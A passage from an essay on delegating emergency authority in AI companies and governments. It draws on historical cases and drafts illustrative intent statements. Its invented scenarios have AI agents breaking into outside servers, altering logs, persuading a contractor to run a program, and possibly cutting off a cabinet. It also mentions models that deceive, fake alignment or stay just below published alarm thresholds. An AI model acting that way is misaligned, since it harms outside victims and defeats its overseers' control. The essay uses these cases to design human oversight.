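The leader who delegated the authority and the person who used it should both answer for the action. In US Army doctrine, a commander may delegate authority but stays responsible for everything the command does or fails to do. Leaders can evade this rule if nobody wrote down what they had delegated.

### What a leader keeps after delegating

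U.S. Army commanders are legally and ethically accountable for their subordinates' failures as well as their accomplishments. They accept risk on their subordinates' behalf, and the subordinates take responsibility for their own initiative. Delegation therefore makes the subordinate responsible without relieving the commander of responsibility. In the 02:00 case, the executives would answer for giving that engineer the power to stop a run, and for the training and limits that came with it. The engineer would answer for checking the test schedule and staying within the limits.

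A vague statement of intent can defeat this arrangement. Suppose the company's statement says only "act responsibly to prevent serious harm", and the engineer stops the run. The chief executive can tell reporters that the company's safety culture worked if the intrusion was real, but if it was an authorized test, can say that no responsible engineer would have thrown away two weeks of work. Subordinates can exploit vague wording too, as some German generals did when they used orders "to destroy the enemy" to justify whatever they wanted to do.

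A company can test the wording of its statement of intent in advance. It could give someone the statement and the facts an engineer would have at 02:00, but not the outcome, and ask whether the engineer was entitled to stop the run. If that person can't tell, the answer in a real incident will probably depend on who has more power the next morning.

### A retreat ordered by word of mouth

By 8 September 1914 the German supreme command in Luxembourg had heard nothing from its First and Second Armies for two days. A gap of about 50 kilometers had opened between them near the river Marne, and British troops were slowly marching into it. The younger Moltke stayed in Luxembourg and sent Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, an intelligence officer, to visit five army headquarters by car.

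Moltke put none of his instructions to Hentsch on paper. Neither man took notes of their last private talk, according to Herwig's *The Marne, 1914* (2020; first published 2009). On the drive, Hentsch told a captain that he regretted having no written orders and feared he would become the scapegoat.

People have disagreed ever since about what Moltke authorized. Hentsch wrote that he had received full powers to order a retreat "in case of necessity". The army's later inquiry described narrower powers. Hentsch could issue binding orders only if a retreat on the right wing had already begun, and only to direct it so that the gap closed. Herwig thinks Moltke probably gave the wider power, while *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik part 4*, an online history, describes the question as still open.

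That evening Hentsch told the Second Army's commander, Karl von Bülow, that the First Army was in danger and that he had the power to order it back. The next morning, after Hentsch had left, an airman reported five enemy columns moving north, and at 9:02 Bülow announced his own army's retreat. Hentsch reached the First Army at 11:30. Its chief of staff, Hermann von Kuhl, objected that his troops were about to turn the French flank. Hentsch replied that the Second Army had been reduced to "cinders", cited his full powers and ordered the First Army to retreat. The First Army's commander was a few hundred meters away, but neither Hentsch nor Kuhl sent for him.

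Even on the narrower version, Bülow's retreat had given Hentsch the authority he used two and a half hours later. But Hentsch may have helped cause that retreat with his gloomy talk the evening before. A company that makes authority conditional should watch for people who help bring about the condition themselves. If an engineer may call the victim once "no executive has answered", the phone log should show that the engineer really tried to reach one.

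Kuhl had no direct telephone line to Luxembourg, so he could not quickly check Hentsch's powers with Moltke. He could have sent an officer by airplane to check the state of the Second Army, whose headquarters was less than 60 kilometers away, but Herwig notes that he chose not to. He had some reason to believe that Hentsch could give the order. *The Hentsch Inquiry* (Edmonds, 2024), a reprint of a British general's 1922 article, explains that German headquarters had long sent out staff officers who could give orders in the chief's name. Herwig argues that Kuhl and his commander should have demanded written orders, but a reply would have taken two days, so the demand would in effect have been a refusal. If Moltke had given Hentsch written orders before he set off, even two sentences long, Kuhl could have read them in a minute.

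Hentsch asked for an inquiry in 1914, but the army did not hold one until 1917, after Moltke had died. Kuhl testified that Hentsch had not exceeded his authority. General Erich Ludendorff signed the findings, which cleared Hentsch of personal blame and left historians to decide whether the retreat had been necessary. Ludendorff was right to separate the question of blame from the question of necessity, but his answer on blame relied on memories nearly three years old. In the 1920s, official historians found almost nothing about the mission in the General Staff's files. Many German officers went on blaming Hentsch, who had died in 1918. Bülow, who had ordered the first retreat, became a field marshal in January 1915.

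A written order would have settled what Hentsch was allowed to do, but he would still have had only limited information when he described each army to the other. *Mission Command During the War of Movement* (Sonnenberger, 2014) attributes the confusion mainly to poor communications and an inadequate command structure.

### Two orders on 11 September 2001

At 9:42 a.m. on 11 September 2001, staff at the Federal Aviation Administration's command center learned from the news that a plane had hit the Pentagon. Ben Sliney, the national operations manager, ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. The 9/11 Commission Report (2004) calls the order unprecedented and says that about 4,500 aircraft soon landed without incident.

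Sliney sent his order through the center he ran to facilities that already took instructions from it. Their staff knew who was giving the order and what they had to do. The disruption was enormous, but the order was also fairly easy to reverse, since the planes could take off again.

The authorization to shoot down an airliner was much less orderly. According to the 9/11 Commission, Vice President Dick Cheney authorized fighters to engage an approaching plane between 10:10 and 10:15. The plane staff were worried about, United 93, had already crashed in Pennsylvania. Cheney said the President had approved the policy in an earlier call. The commission found no documentary evidence of that call, although the records were incomplete. An aide suggested that Cheney confirm the order with the President, and he did within minutes.

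The authorization reached the regional air defense headquarters at 10:31. Officers there did not pass it to the fighters over Washington and New York because they were unsure how the pilots should act on it. Leaders in Washington believed those pilots had orders to shoot, but the pilots had been told only to identify aircraft. Other fighters later took off from a base near Washington with permission to fire that came through the Secret Service, outside the military chain of command. Neither the President nor the Vice President knew about these fighters.

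The officers had good reason to hesitate, since a mistake would have killed a planeload of passengers. The greater failure was that the leaders did not know which pilots could fire. An executive who tells a meeting that "the night shift can cut access" should check that the night shift has heard this and knows when it applies.

### Eisenhower's secret instructions

President Dwight Eisenhower had to plan for an emergency in which nobody could reach him. In the mid-1950s he approved advance instructions for using nuclear weapons in the air defense of US territory, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. He issued broader guidelines in 1957 and approved detailed instructions for senior commanders in late 1959.

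These instructions had much of what Hentsch lacked. They were in writing and went to specified commanders, including the head of Strategic Air Command. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* reproduces his version with deletions. It covers what to do when approved procedures have confirmed a nuclear attack on the United States and nobody can reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* adds that the commander must respect agreements with allies when launching from their territory and must warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. The possibility of recall left some chance of correcting a mistake.

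But the public did not know that Eisenhower had predelegated authority to use nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) appeared almost forty years after he approved the detailed instructions. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported that specialists had long assumed such a policy existed, and that the White House still would not comment.

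Voters had elected Eisenhower twice, so he had a better claim than any general to decide who could act in his place. But voters could not judge this delegation of authority, because they did not know about it. Keeping the procedures secret made sense, because an enemy who knew them might try to disrupt or imitate them. The case for hiding the policy's existence was weaker, because the Soviet Union would have had less to gain from killing the president if it had known that American generals could retaliate without him.

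Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a rule for AI decisions that would suit this case: officials may classify a record's contents but never its existence. An AI company could publish which kinds of action its on-call staff may take and how often they have taken them, but keep its alarm thresholds private, because a capable model might read a published threshold and stay just below it. A government could let a committee of legislators inspect the details in closed session.

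| Case | Authority beforehand | Who knew at the time | What happened afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hentsch's order to retreat | Spoken, with disputed limits | Moltke and a few officers | An inquiry cleared him more than two and a half years later |
| Sliney's landing order | His post, used in an unprecedented way | The facilities that had to carry it out | The commission praised how controllers handled it |
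| The shoot-down order | Spoken, through the Vice President | Leaders in Washington, but not the pilots already overhead | The commission had to reconstruct it from incomplete records |
| Eisenhower's instructions | Written, with conditions | Selected officials and commanders | The public saw the first documents in 1998 |

### Stopping your own system and deciding for others

An engineer who stops a training run is using the company's power over its own property. The company can agree to this beforehand, and it bears most of the loss if the engineer is wrong, so the public has little reason to object, however junior the engineer is. The public has more reason to object when people outside the company depend on the model, for example if it helps dispatch ambulances.

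An official needs legal authority to order a company to stop. An agreed statement of intent can guide how the official uses that authority, but it cannot grant it. In 1952 the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, although he argued that a strike would endanger national security. An official who shut down a developer's data center because of a policy paper's instruction to "act early" could expect a similar challenge.

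The law also limits who may use an official's power. A US statute lets the president delegate functions to heads of agencies and to other officials whose appointments need Senate approval. The president has to put the delegation in writing and publish it, and remains responsible for what the official does. In Britain, civil servants can usually exercise a minister's powers in the minister's name, while the minister answers to Parliament. A government that wants a duty officer to act at 02:00 has to establish the officer's chain of legal authority well in advance.

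The hardest decisions to justify are those a company makes on the public's behalf, because approval from its board is not approval from the public. A developer with limited computing power might have to choose whether hospitals or banks keep access to a model. It might also let agents continue an intrusion for an hour so that its security team can trace them, which puts the victim at risk without their consent.

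When nobody else can decide in time, the company can choose the step that leaves the authorities the most options, tell them immediately, and hand over the decision once someone with a public mandate is ready to make it. For foreseeable choices, such as which customers keep access, it could ask a regulator to approve the order of priority beforehand.

### Who pays, and who is protected?

Employers are generally liable for harm their staff cause in the course of their work, but an employee can also be personally liable. A written delegation helps an engineer show that stopping the run was part of the job. The company could also promise to pay the engineer's legal costs and any damages, but that promise wouldn't make an illegal act legal. An engineer who breaks into the victim's server to remove a program may be committing a crime even if the chief executive approved. As Rosenbacke and colleagues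 point out, the Nuremberg tribunal ruled that acting on someone else's instruction does not transfer responsibility for the act.

Whistleblower laws solve only part of the problem. California's Senate Bill 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or a superior, but only if their work includes assessing or managing critical safety incidents, which might not include every engineer on call. The law protects them for reporting a danger, but the engineer at 02:00 needs protection for stopping a run. It may not cover a call to the victim either, since the victim is neither an authority nor a superior.

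Stop-work authority is closer to what the engineer needs. Rosenbacke and colleagues list it among fifty older ways of letting someone say no. On US offshore installations, a worker who sees a danger can stop the job, and nobody may punish them for it. An AI company could put the same right into its employment contracts, where staff could enforce it more easily than a line in a safety policy. The protection should cover honest mistakes within the delegated limits, but not false reports like Yoshida's.

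### Reviewing the decision afterward

Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge how someone decided, whatever the outcome. Reviewers would ask whether the person disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered any warning in writing. Someone who made a reasonable choice that turned out badly could then cite the record. Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn that heavy personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

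Reviewers find it hard to ignore an outcome they already know. A company could give them only the logs and messages the engineer had at the time, and have them write down their view before they learn what the traffic was. It should do this within days, while people still remember what they thought. The reviewers should also examine what the executives did, including whether they gave clear instructions and made sure the engineer was trained to use them, because reviewing only the engineer's actions would let the executives escape the responsibility they were supposed to keep.

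Approval after the event is a poor substitute for authority beforehand. Moltke was reassured when Hentsch returned and reported to him, but that did not protect Hentsch once people began looking for someone to blame. An engineer who has to hope for the executives' approval will also hesitate more than one who already has it in writing.

### Does "Who Can Say No?" conflict with wide delegation?

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every consequential AI decision should have a named owner who can explain it later. The owner must be a person rather than a committee or job title, and senior enough for their ownership to be meaningful. Before anyone acts, a record should show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, and whether anyone could still stop and undo it.

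Taken literally, this would rule out the engineer, a junior employee on a night shift with no time for a formal challenge while agents are inside another company's systems. But a company could split the record in two. An executive would sign the delegation in calm conditions, after someone had challenged it and received an answer. At 02:00 the engineer would add a name, a time, the action and a one-line reason, and complete the rest in the morning. The executive would be responsible for the decision to delegate and the engineer for the decision to act, which is how the Army divides responsibility.

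The proposal also treats stopping differently from starting. It cites rocket launches, where a single "no-go" from any station holds the countdown. That model supports giving many people the power to pause a run or cut an agent's access. But publishing a warning or calling the government is a new action rather than a refusal, so a senior owner should normally approve it.

The other proposal relevant to delegation is a supervisor who can stop certain actions. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues would add independent funding and the authority to block a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run, releasing a highly capable model or letting agents work outside a closed test environment. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive. Participating companies would pay into a common fund, so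 none would pay its own supervisor directly.

A supervisor could help the engineer by supporting a stop that the executives want to reverse. But engineers might start leaving difficult stops to the supervisor, who may be asleep. The company would have to make clear that the supervisor's authority adds to the engineers' own. It would also need a rule for conflicting instructions. If the supervisor says stop and an executive says continue, the engineer should stop, and the executive should have to appeal to the independent body that oversees the supervisor. The authors suggest keeping an emergency stop short unless that body extends it, which limits the damage if the stop was a mistake.

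Their evidence is limited. They describe their fifty examples as illustrations and do not claim that arrangements from other industries will work for AI. They also disclose that three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions. They acknowledge that a supervisor with broad powers may still fail to use them. The Swiss financial regulator had been worried about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023, but never used its strongest power. They would therefore also record a supervisor's decisions not to act, and a company could ask for the same record when an engineer considers stopping a run but lets it continue.

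## What would an intent statement for an AI developer or a government say?

An intent statement for an AI crisis would fit on one page. It would give the purpose, the desired result, an order of priorities, which decisions named people may make without asking permission, and the date their authority ends. The two statements below are illustrations that no company or government has adopted. The developer's version mostly works in the 02:00 case but fails in a harder one, so it needs revising.

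### What Grant and Sherman wrote

In the spring of 1864 Grant commanded all the Union armies and had to direct a campaign in Georgia while he fought in Virginia. His letter to Sherman of 4 April and Sherman's reply together contain most of what an intent statement needs. The Army's manual quotes only part of Grant's letter, but *Memoirs of General William T. Sherman* prints both letters in full.

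| Part | What the generals wrote |
|---|---|
| Purpose | All the Union armies would work together, "somewhat toward a common centre" |
| What others would do | Grant would attack Lee's army, Butler would approach Richmond from the south, and Banks would attack Mobile |
| Result | Sherman was to break up Johnston's army, get far into enemy country and damage its war resources |
| Freedom of method | Grant described only the work and left Sherman "free to execute it in your own way" |
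| Reserved decision | Nobody except Banks was to move until Grant gave the order |
| Confirmation | Sherman sent his plan and promised to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or Banks |

Most of Grant's letter describes the other armies, so Sherman could see whom he would endanger if he let Johnston slip away. On 19 April Grant added guidance in case the Confederates abandoned one front to concentrate on the other. If Johnston's troops showed signs of joining Lee, Sherman was to follow them as far as he could. Grant sent this second letter with a staff officer, who was to spend a day filling in whatever the letters had left out.

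The letters could be short because Grant and Sherman had already talked. In his official report, reprinted in *The Memoirs of General Ulysses S. Grant*, Grant explained that he gave no more specific written instructions because he had discussed the plans with Sherman and was satisfied that Sherman understood them. A company that copied the letter without first having that conversation would probably get a worse result.

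Even friends like Grant and Sherman may not have understood each other completely. The U.S. Army presents Sherman's reply as proof that he grasped the intent, but the historian Stephen Davis points out that Grant wrote "break up" and Sherman answered that he was to "knock" Johnston. In *Atlanta Campaign*, Davis attributes the weaker verb to Sherman's dislike of large battles, at which he was mediocre. One word in a friendly letter is thin evidence, but Sherman's campaign fits this reading. He mostly marched around Johnston's positions, and reinforcements had made the Confederate army larger at the end of June than it had been in April. Sherman had kept Johnston busy, as the purpose required, but had not yet broken up Johnston's army.

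The generals later disagreed about the end state too. Grant's letter does not mention Atlanta. Sherman wrote in his memoirs that his objective was Johnston's army, wherever it went, and not the city. Grant listed both the army and the city. If Sherman had taken Atlanta while Johnston's army escaped intact, one general might have called it a success and the other a failure. Anyone who confirms an intent should therefore restate the intended result as well as the plan, and the superior should ask about any word that has changed.

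### A statement for a developer

In *Commander's Intent Defined*, Ettore suggests that his fellow U.S. Marines begin their description of the end state with "Final result desired is". He warns against useless phrases such as "we will attack vigorously" and against using the statement to assign tasks. In the draft below, only the first three points are intent in his sense, and the rest set out who may do what.

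> *Illustrative first draft for a frontier developer*
>
> 1. We protect people outside the company from harm by our AI systems, even when that means losing work, money or time.
> 2. We have succeeded when the system can do no further harm, the people it affected know about it, and we can establish what happened.
> 3. When these aims conflict, put lives and health first, then other people's systems and data, then evidence, then our own work.
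> 4. The engineer on duty may cut an agent's access to tools and pause a training run.
> 5. The senior manager on duty may withdraw a model from customers.
> 6. If no executive answers within ten minutes, the engineer may phone an outside victim and give the affected addresses and times.
> 7. Only executives may issue a public warning, call the government, delete a model or restart anything that someone has stopped. Nobody may enter another party's systems without the owner's consent or legal authority.
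> 8. As soon as you have acted, tell the senior manager and the executives what you did and what you don't know.
> 9. This statement expires six months after the chief executive signs it, or when we start training a more capable model, whichever comes first.

The first three points total 68 words, shorter than most of the military statements Klein collected. Points 4 to 7 follow the earlier distinction between reversible and irreversible decisions. The statement has an expiry date so that the executives have to reread it, since a statement that suited last year's model may give an engineer too much or too little authority over this year's.

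### A statement for a government

A government's statement can rely only on powers the law already grants. The draft below assumes a country where the head of an AI agency may order a developer to suspend a system. The United States has no federal AI law of this kind, so an American version would have to leave out point 5 or wait for Congress to pass one.

> *Illustration: first draft for a government*
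>
> 1. We protect the public from severe harm by AI systems while keeping essential services running.
> 2. We want the system off or back under its owner's control, hospitals, power and water working, and affected governments aware of the danger.
> 3. When these aims conflict, saving lives comes first, then stopping the spread of the system, then preserving evidence, then limiting commercial losses.
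> 4. The duty officer may warn agencies, companies and foreign counterparts, and may ask a developer for its logs.
> 5. The head of the AI agency may order one developer to suspend one system for up to 24 hours. If the head does not answer within ten minutes, the deputy may give the order.
> 6. Only the minister may extend that order or apply it to several developers. Only the cabinet may shut down a national network or power supply. Silence from the minister or the cabinet never counts as approval.
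> 7. The duty officer reports to the minister within 30 minutes. The minister reports every order to the legislature within seven days.
> 8. This statement expires after one year, or 30 days after a new government takes office.

The duty officer's powers are deliberately limited mostly to collecting and passing on information, because a warning to a developer at 02:10 may stop the harm sooner than an order that lawyers approve at 04:00.

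The rising levels of approval follow Gruetzemacher, who wants more senior people to authorize more damaging steps. He also suggests that officials may need a protocol that shuts down critical infrastructure by default if they cannot reach the people who control it. The draft instead keeps it running by default. By his own account, a shutdown on that scale could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, and he wants very strong evidence before anyone orders it. Losing contact is weak evidence, since a storm can cut a phone line as easily as an AI system can. The drawback is that a system able to isolate the cabinet could also prevent it from acting. A government worried about that should name successors to the cabinet rather than have a loss of contact trigger a shutdown.

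### The developer's statement at 02:00

In the invented case, the duty officer confirms by 02:02 that the traffic is not an authorized test. Point 4 allows the engineer to cut the agents' access, and point 3 puts the company's own work last. The cut works, so the engineer leaves the executives to decide whether to stop the run and starts phoning them. If none has answered by 02:12, the engineer may call the victim.

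But an executive might answer at 02:05, want to consult the others and hang up. Under point 6, the engineer would then lose permission to call the victim because someone had answered, even if the executives talked until 03:30. Yoshida faced the same kind of open-ended wait at Fukushima. Permission should instead depend on whether an executive has made a decision.

### When stopping the agents would cut off hospitals

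Suppose that on another night the agents have broken into servers that also run a model for 40 hospitals. Pharmacists use the model to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. The agents are attacking other companies from these servers, and the quickest way to stop them is to close the servers' only outside connection, which would also cut off the hospitals. The hospitals' older backup software takes 20 minutes to start. The agents have also altered their logs, so the only reliable record of what they did is in the servers' working memory, and turning off the power would erase it.

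The first draft fails here in several ways. Closing the connection cuts the agents' access, which the engineer may do under point 4, but it also withdraws a model from customers, which point 5 leaves to the senior manager. The draft describes technical steps without considering their side effects. It also has no fallback if the manager doesn't answer. An engineer who remembers that preserving evidence ranks below protecting other people's systems might turn off the power, even though disconnecting the servers would stop the attack just as well and preserve the record.

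| Point | First draft | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The engineer on duty may cut an agent's access to tools and pause a training run. | The engineer on duty may cut an agent's access to tools and pause a training run, *unless this would stop a service on the critical list. Take the smallest step that stops the harm. Disconnect machines, but do not power them off or wipe them.* |
| 5 | The senior manager on duty may withdraw a model from customers. | The senior manager on duty may withdraw a model from customers. *For a service on the critical list, start the backup first, unless the service itself is endangering people. If the manager has not decided within ten minutes, the engineer may decide.* |
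| 6 | If no executive answers within ten minutes, the engineer may phone an outside victim and give the affected addresses and times. | If no executive *has decided* within ten minutes *of the first call*, the engineer may phone an outside victim and give the affected addresses and times. |

With the revised wording, the engineer looks for a smaller step and by 02:07 has blocked all traffic except to the hospitals' addresses. The agents can no longer reach the other companies. The engineer called the manager at 02:02 and still has no answer at 02:12, so the engineer asks the hospitals to start their backup. The backup is running by 02:32, and the engineer closes the connection, leaving the servers on with their memory intact.

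The agents could still have attacked the hospitals during those 25 minutes. O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar danger in a scenario where a company decides against keeping a misused model available to trusted customers because attackers could break into those customers' accounts. If the agents began altering the prescription checks, the exception in point 5 would apply and the engineer should cut the hospitals off at once.

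Point 3 is unchanged, because ranking lives first doesn't settle a case in which either choice puts lives at risk. The backup does more to settle such a case than any wording could, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend writing backup plans into customers' contracts.

Each revision also makes the statement longer. If the company added a clause after every drill, the statement would soon be too long for anyone to remember at night. The company should keep the critical list and the backup instructions on a separate sheet, and cut old wording whenever it adds more.

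### Intent compared with if-then commitments

Several frontier developers already use a different tool, the if-then commitment, which is a promise that pairs a trigger with a response. In the main example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), the trigger is a model that could guide a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer must then ensure that determined users cannot get such advice and that terrorists are very unlikely to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If it can't do both, it must not release or even store the model.

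People who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. The promise also gives testers something definite to measure and is something a regulator could enforce, unlike a broad statement such as "we protect people outside the company."

Checking a trigger can still be difficult. The ideal test would ask novices to build a real weapon with the model's help, which would be unacceptable. Testers therefore use easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology, and can set the trigger early to leave a margin for error. A model may also do better once someone finds a more effective way to prompt it. Specialists may need weeks to judge all this, far longer than the few minutes an engineer has to make a decision at 02:00.

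Incident rules are simpler to audit. For "if agents reach an outside system, cut their access", an auditor can compare the time of the alert with the time of the cut. But suppose the agents email a contractor and persuade him to run a program on his employer's computers. The agents have not entered an outside system themselves, so the rule may not apply, although the harm is the same. An engineer who knows that the rule is meant to protect outsiders would cut the agents' access anyway.

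Triggers also help only if someone adopts them in time and then acts on them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an online post, imagines a promise written in 2020 to pause AI development if a model appeared to deceive people or only pretended to share their aims. It argues that models have since done this or come close, so companies should pause as if they had made the promise. Because no company made it, their failure to pause tells us little about whether they would keep a real one. A trigger worded this loosely would also let a company that wanted to continue argue for months about what counts as deception.

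A company can combine the two by treating each rule as the minimum response. The engineer must cut access when the trigger occurs, and may do more if the intent calls for it. To do less, as in the hospital case, the engineer would need the senior manager's agreement, or the authority that passes down when the manager doesn't decide. The engineer would also have to record the reason, so that an auditor could check every exception. Each rule should also include its purpose, as in "cut their access in order to protect the other system's owner", so that the engineer can recognize a case that the rule's author missed.

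A company could tie delegated authority to capability triggers. When tests show that a model is approaching a dangerous ability, the company could end the current intent statement early and require new drills before anyone on shift receives authority over that model.

### How to test a draft

Shattuck gave superiors and subordinates the same unexpected situations separately. A developer or government could adapt this method to test the wording of its intent statement as well as the people who use it. The following procedure is a proposal, and its figures are invented.

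1. Someone who did not write the statement prepares eight surprises. A few should be false alarms, and in at least two, stopping the system should hurt somebody.
2. The executives who will sign the statement write down, for each surprise, every response they would accept. This answers the criticism that Shattuck's test was too narrow.
3. Engineers and senior managers answer alone, with a time limit. They write what they would do, whom they would tell and which point of the statement they relied on.
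4. Everyone compares the answers and the reasoning. If people read a sentence in different ways, the company rewrites it. If they understood it but didn't know how to disconnect a server, they need training. If the executives disagree among themselves, they have to settle that before they delegate anything.
5. Different people answer new surprises using the revised draft, because those who have discussed the old ones already know the answers.
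6. The board approves the statement, the chief executive signs it, and an executive explains it to each shift in person. The company then runs an unannounced drill every three months, at least one of them at night.

The company should set a pass mark for each delegated decision before the test. It might tolerate one unacceptable answer in five for cutting an agent's access, which is easy to restore, but only one in twenty for phoning a victim. If the engineers still fall below the pass mark after two rounds of revision and training, the senior manager should make that decision instead.

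If the managers do no better on the same surprises, however, moving the decision up would add delay without improving it, and an automatic rule or a second engineer would be a better remedy. If engineers wait too long to use their authority, the company should not withdraw it for that reason. They probably need a clearer default or a reason to believe that the executives will support them.

An engineer who breaks into the victim's server during a drill, or hides what they did, should immediately lose their delegated authority until the company understands why they did it. If several people do the same, the company should suspend that authority for everyone.

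Small tests can make a team look safer than it is. Engineers with a true error rate of 14 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of answering all 20 questions about phoning a victim acceptably. With 60 questions, engineers with an error rate of about 5 percent would have roughly the same chance of a perfect score. These figures assume that the answers are independent, but several answers from the same engineer are not. A company would probably need a year of drills before it could claim it had met the stricter mark.

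### Will companies write statements that mean nothing?

A company has good reasons to keep its statement vague. Precise wording can embarrass the company later or help someone sue it. OpenAI's charter pledge to assist a rival, for example, leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

Asking outside readers whether the engineer may stop the run would expose a vague intent statement but not a self-serving one. For example, every reader would understand "keep the service running unless the chief executive orders otherwise". Reviewers should therefore also ask what losses the company has agreed to accept. In the draft above, the company accepts losing work, money and time.

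Publishing the intent statement would let customers, staff and officials compare it with what the company does. It might also encourage lawyers to remove anything definite, or lead the company to publish one version and train its engineers on another. Publishing the results of drills would make that harder, especially if reviewers chose some of the surprises in the drills and could question engineers directly.

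Outside review is stronger when the reviewer can reject the statement. O'Brien and colleagues cite US rules that required applicants for a nuclear operating license to submit emergency plans and let the government approve or reject chemical plants' security plans. An AI agency with similar authority could reject a statement that ranked the company's schedule above the safety of outsiders. A consultant hired by the company would find it harder to do so.

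Board approval mainly protects the engineer. Once the directors have accepted in writing that a false alarm may mean losing two weeks of work, the executives cannot easily claim that nobody authorized the stop. Board approval does less to prevent a self-serving intent statement, because directors may care about the release date as much as executives do. The directors should at least answer the 02:00 case themselves before they vote, so they know what they are approving.

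None of this would stop a company from ignoring its own statement. The Carnegie Endowment hopes that voluntary if-then commitments will serve as prototypes for regulation, and intent statements could do the same. A law could require each frontier developer to adopt a statement, drill its staff and submit the results, without dictating the statement's wording. The regulator could then penalize a company for failing to hold the drills, which is much easier to prove than bad faith.
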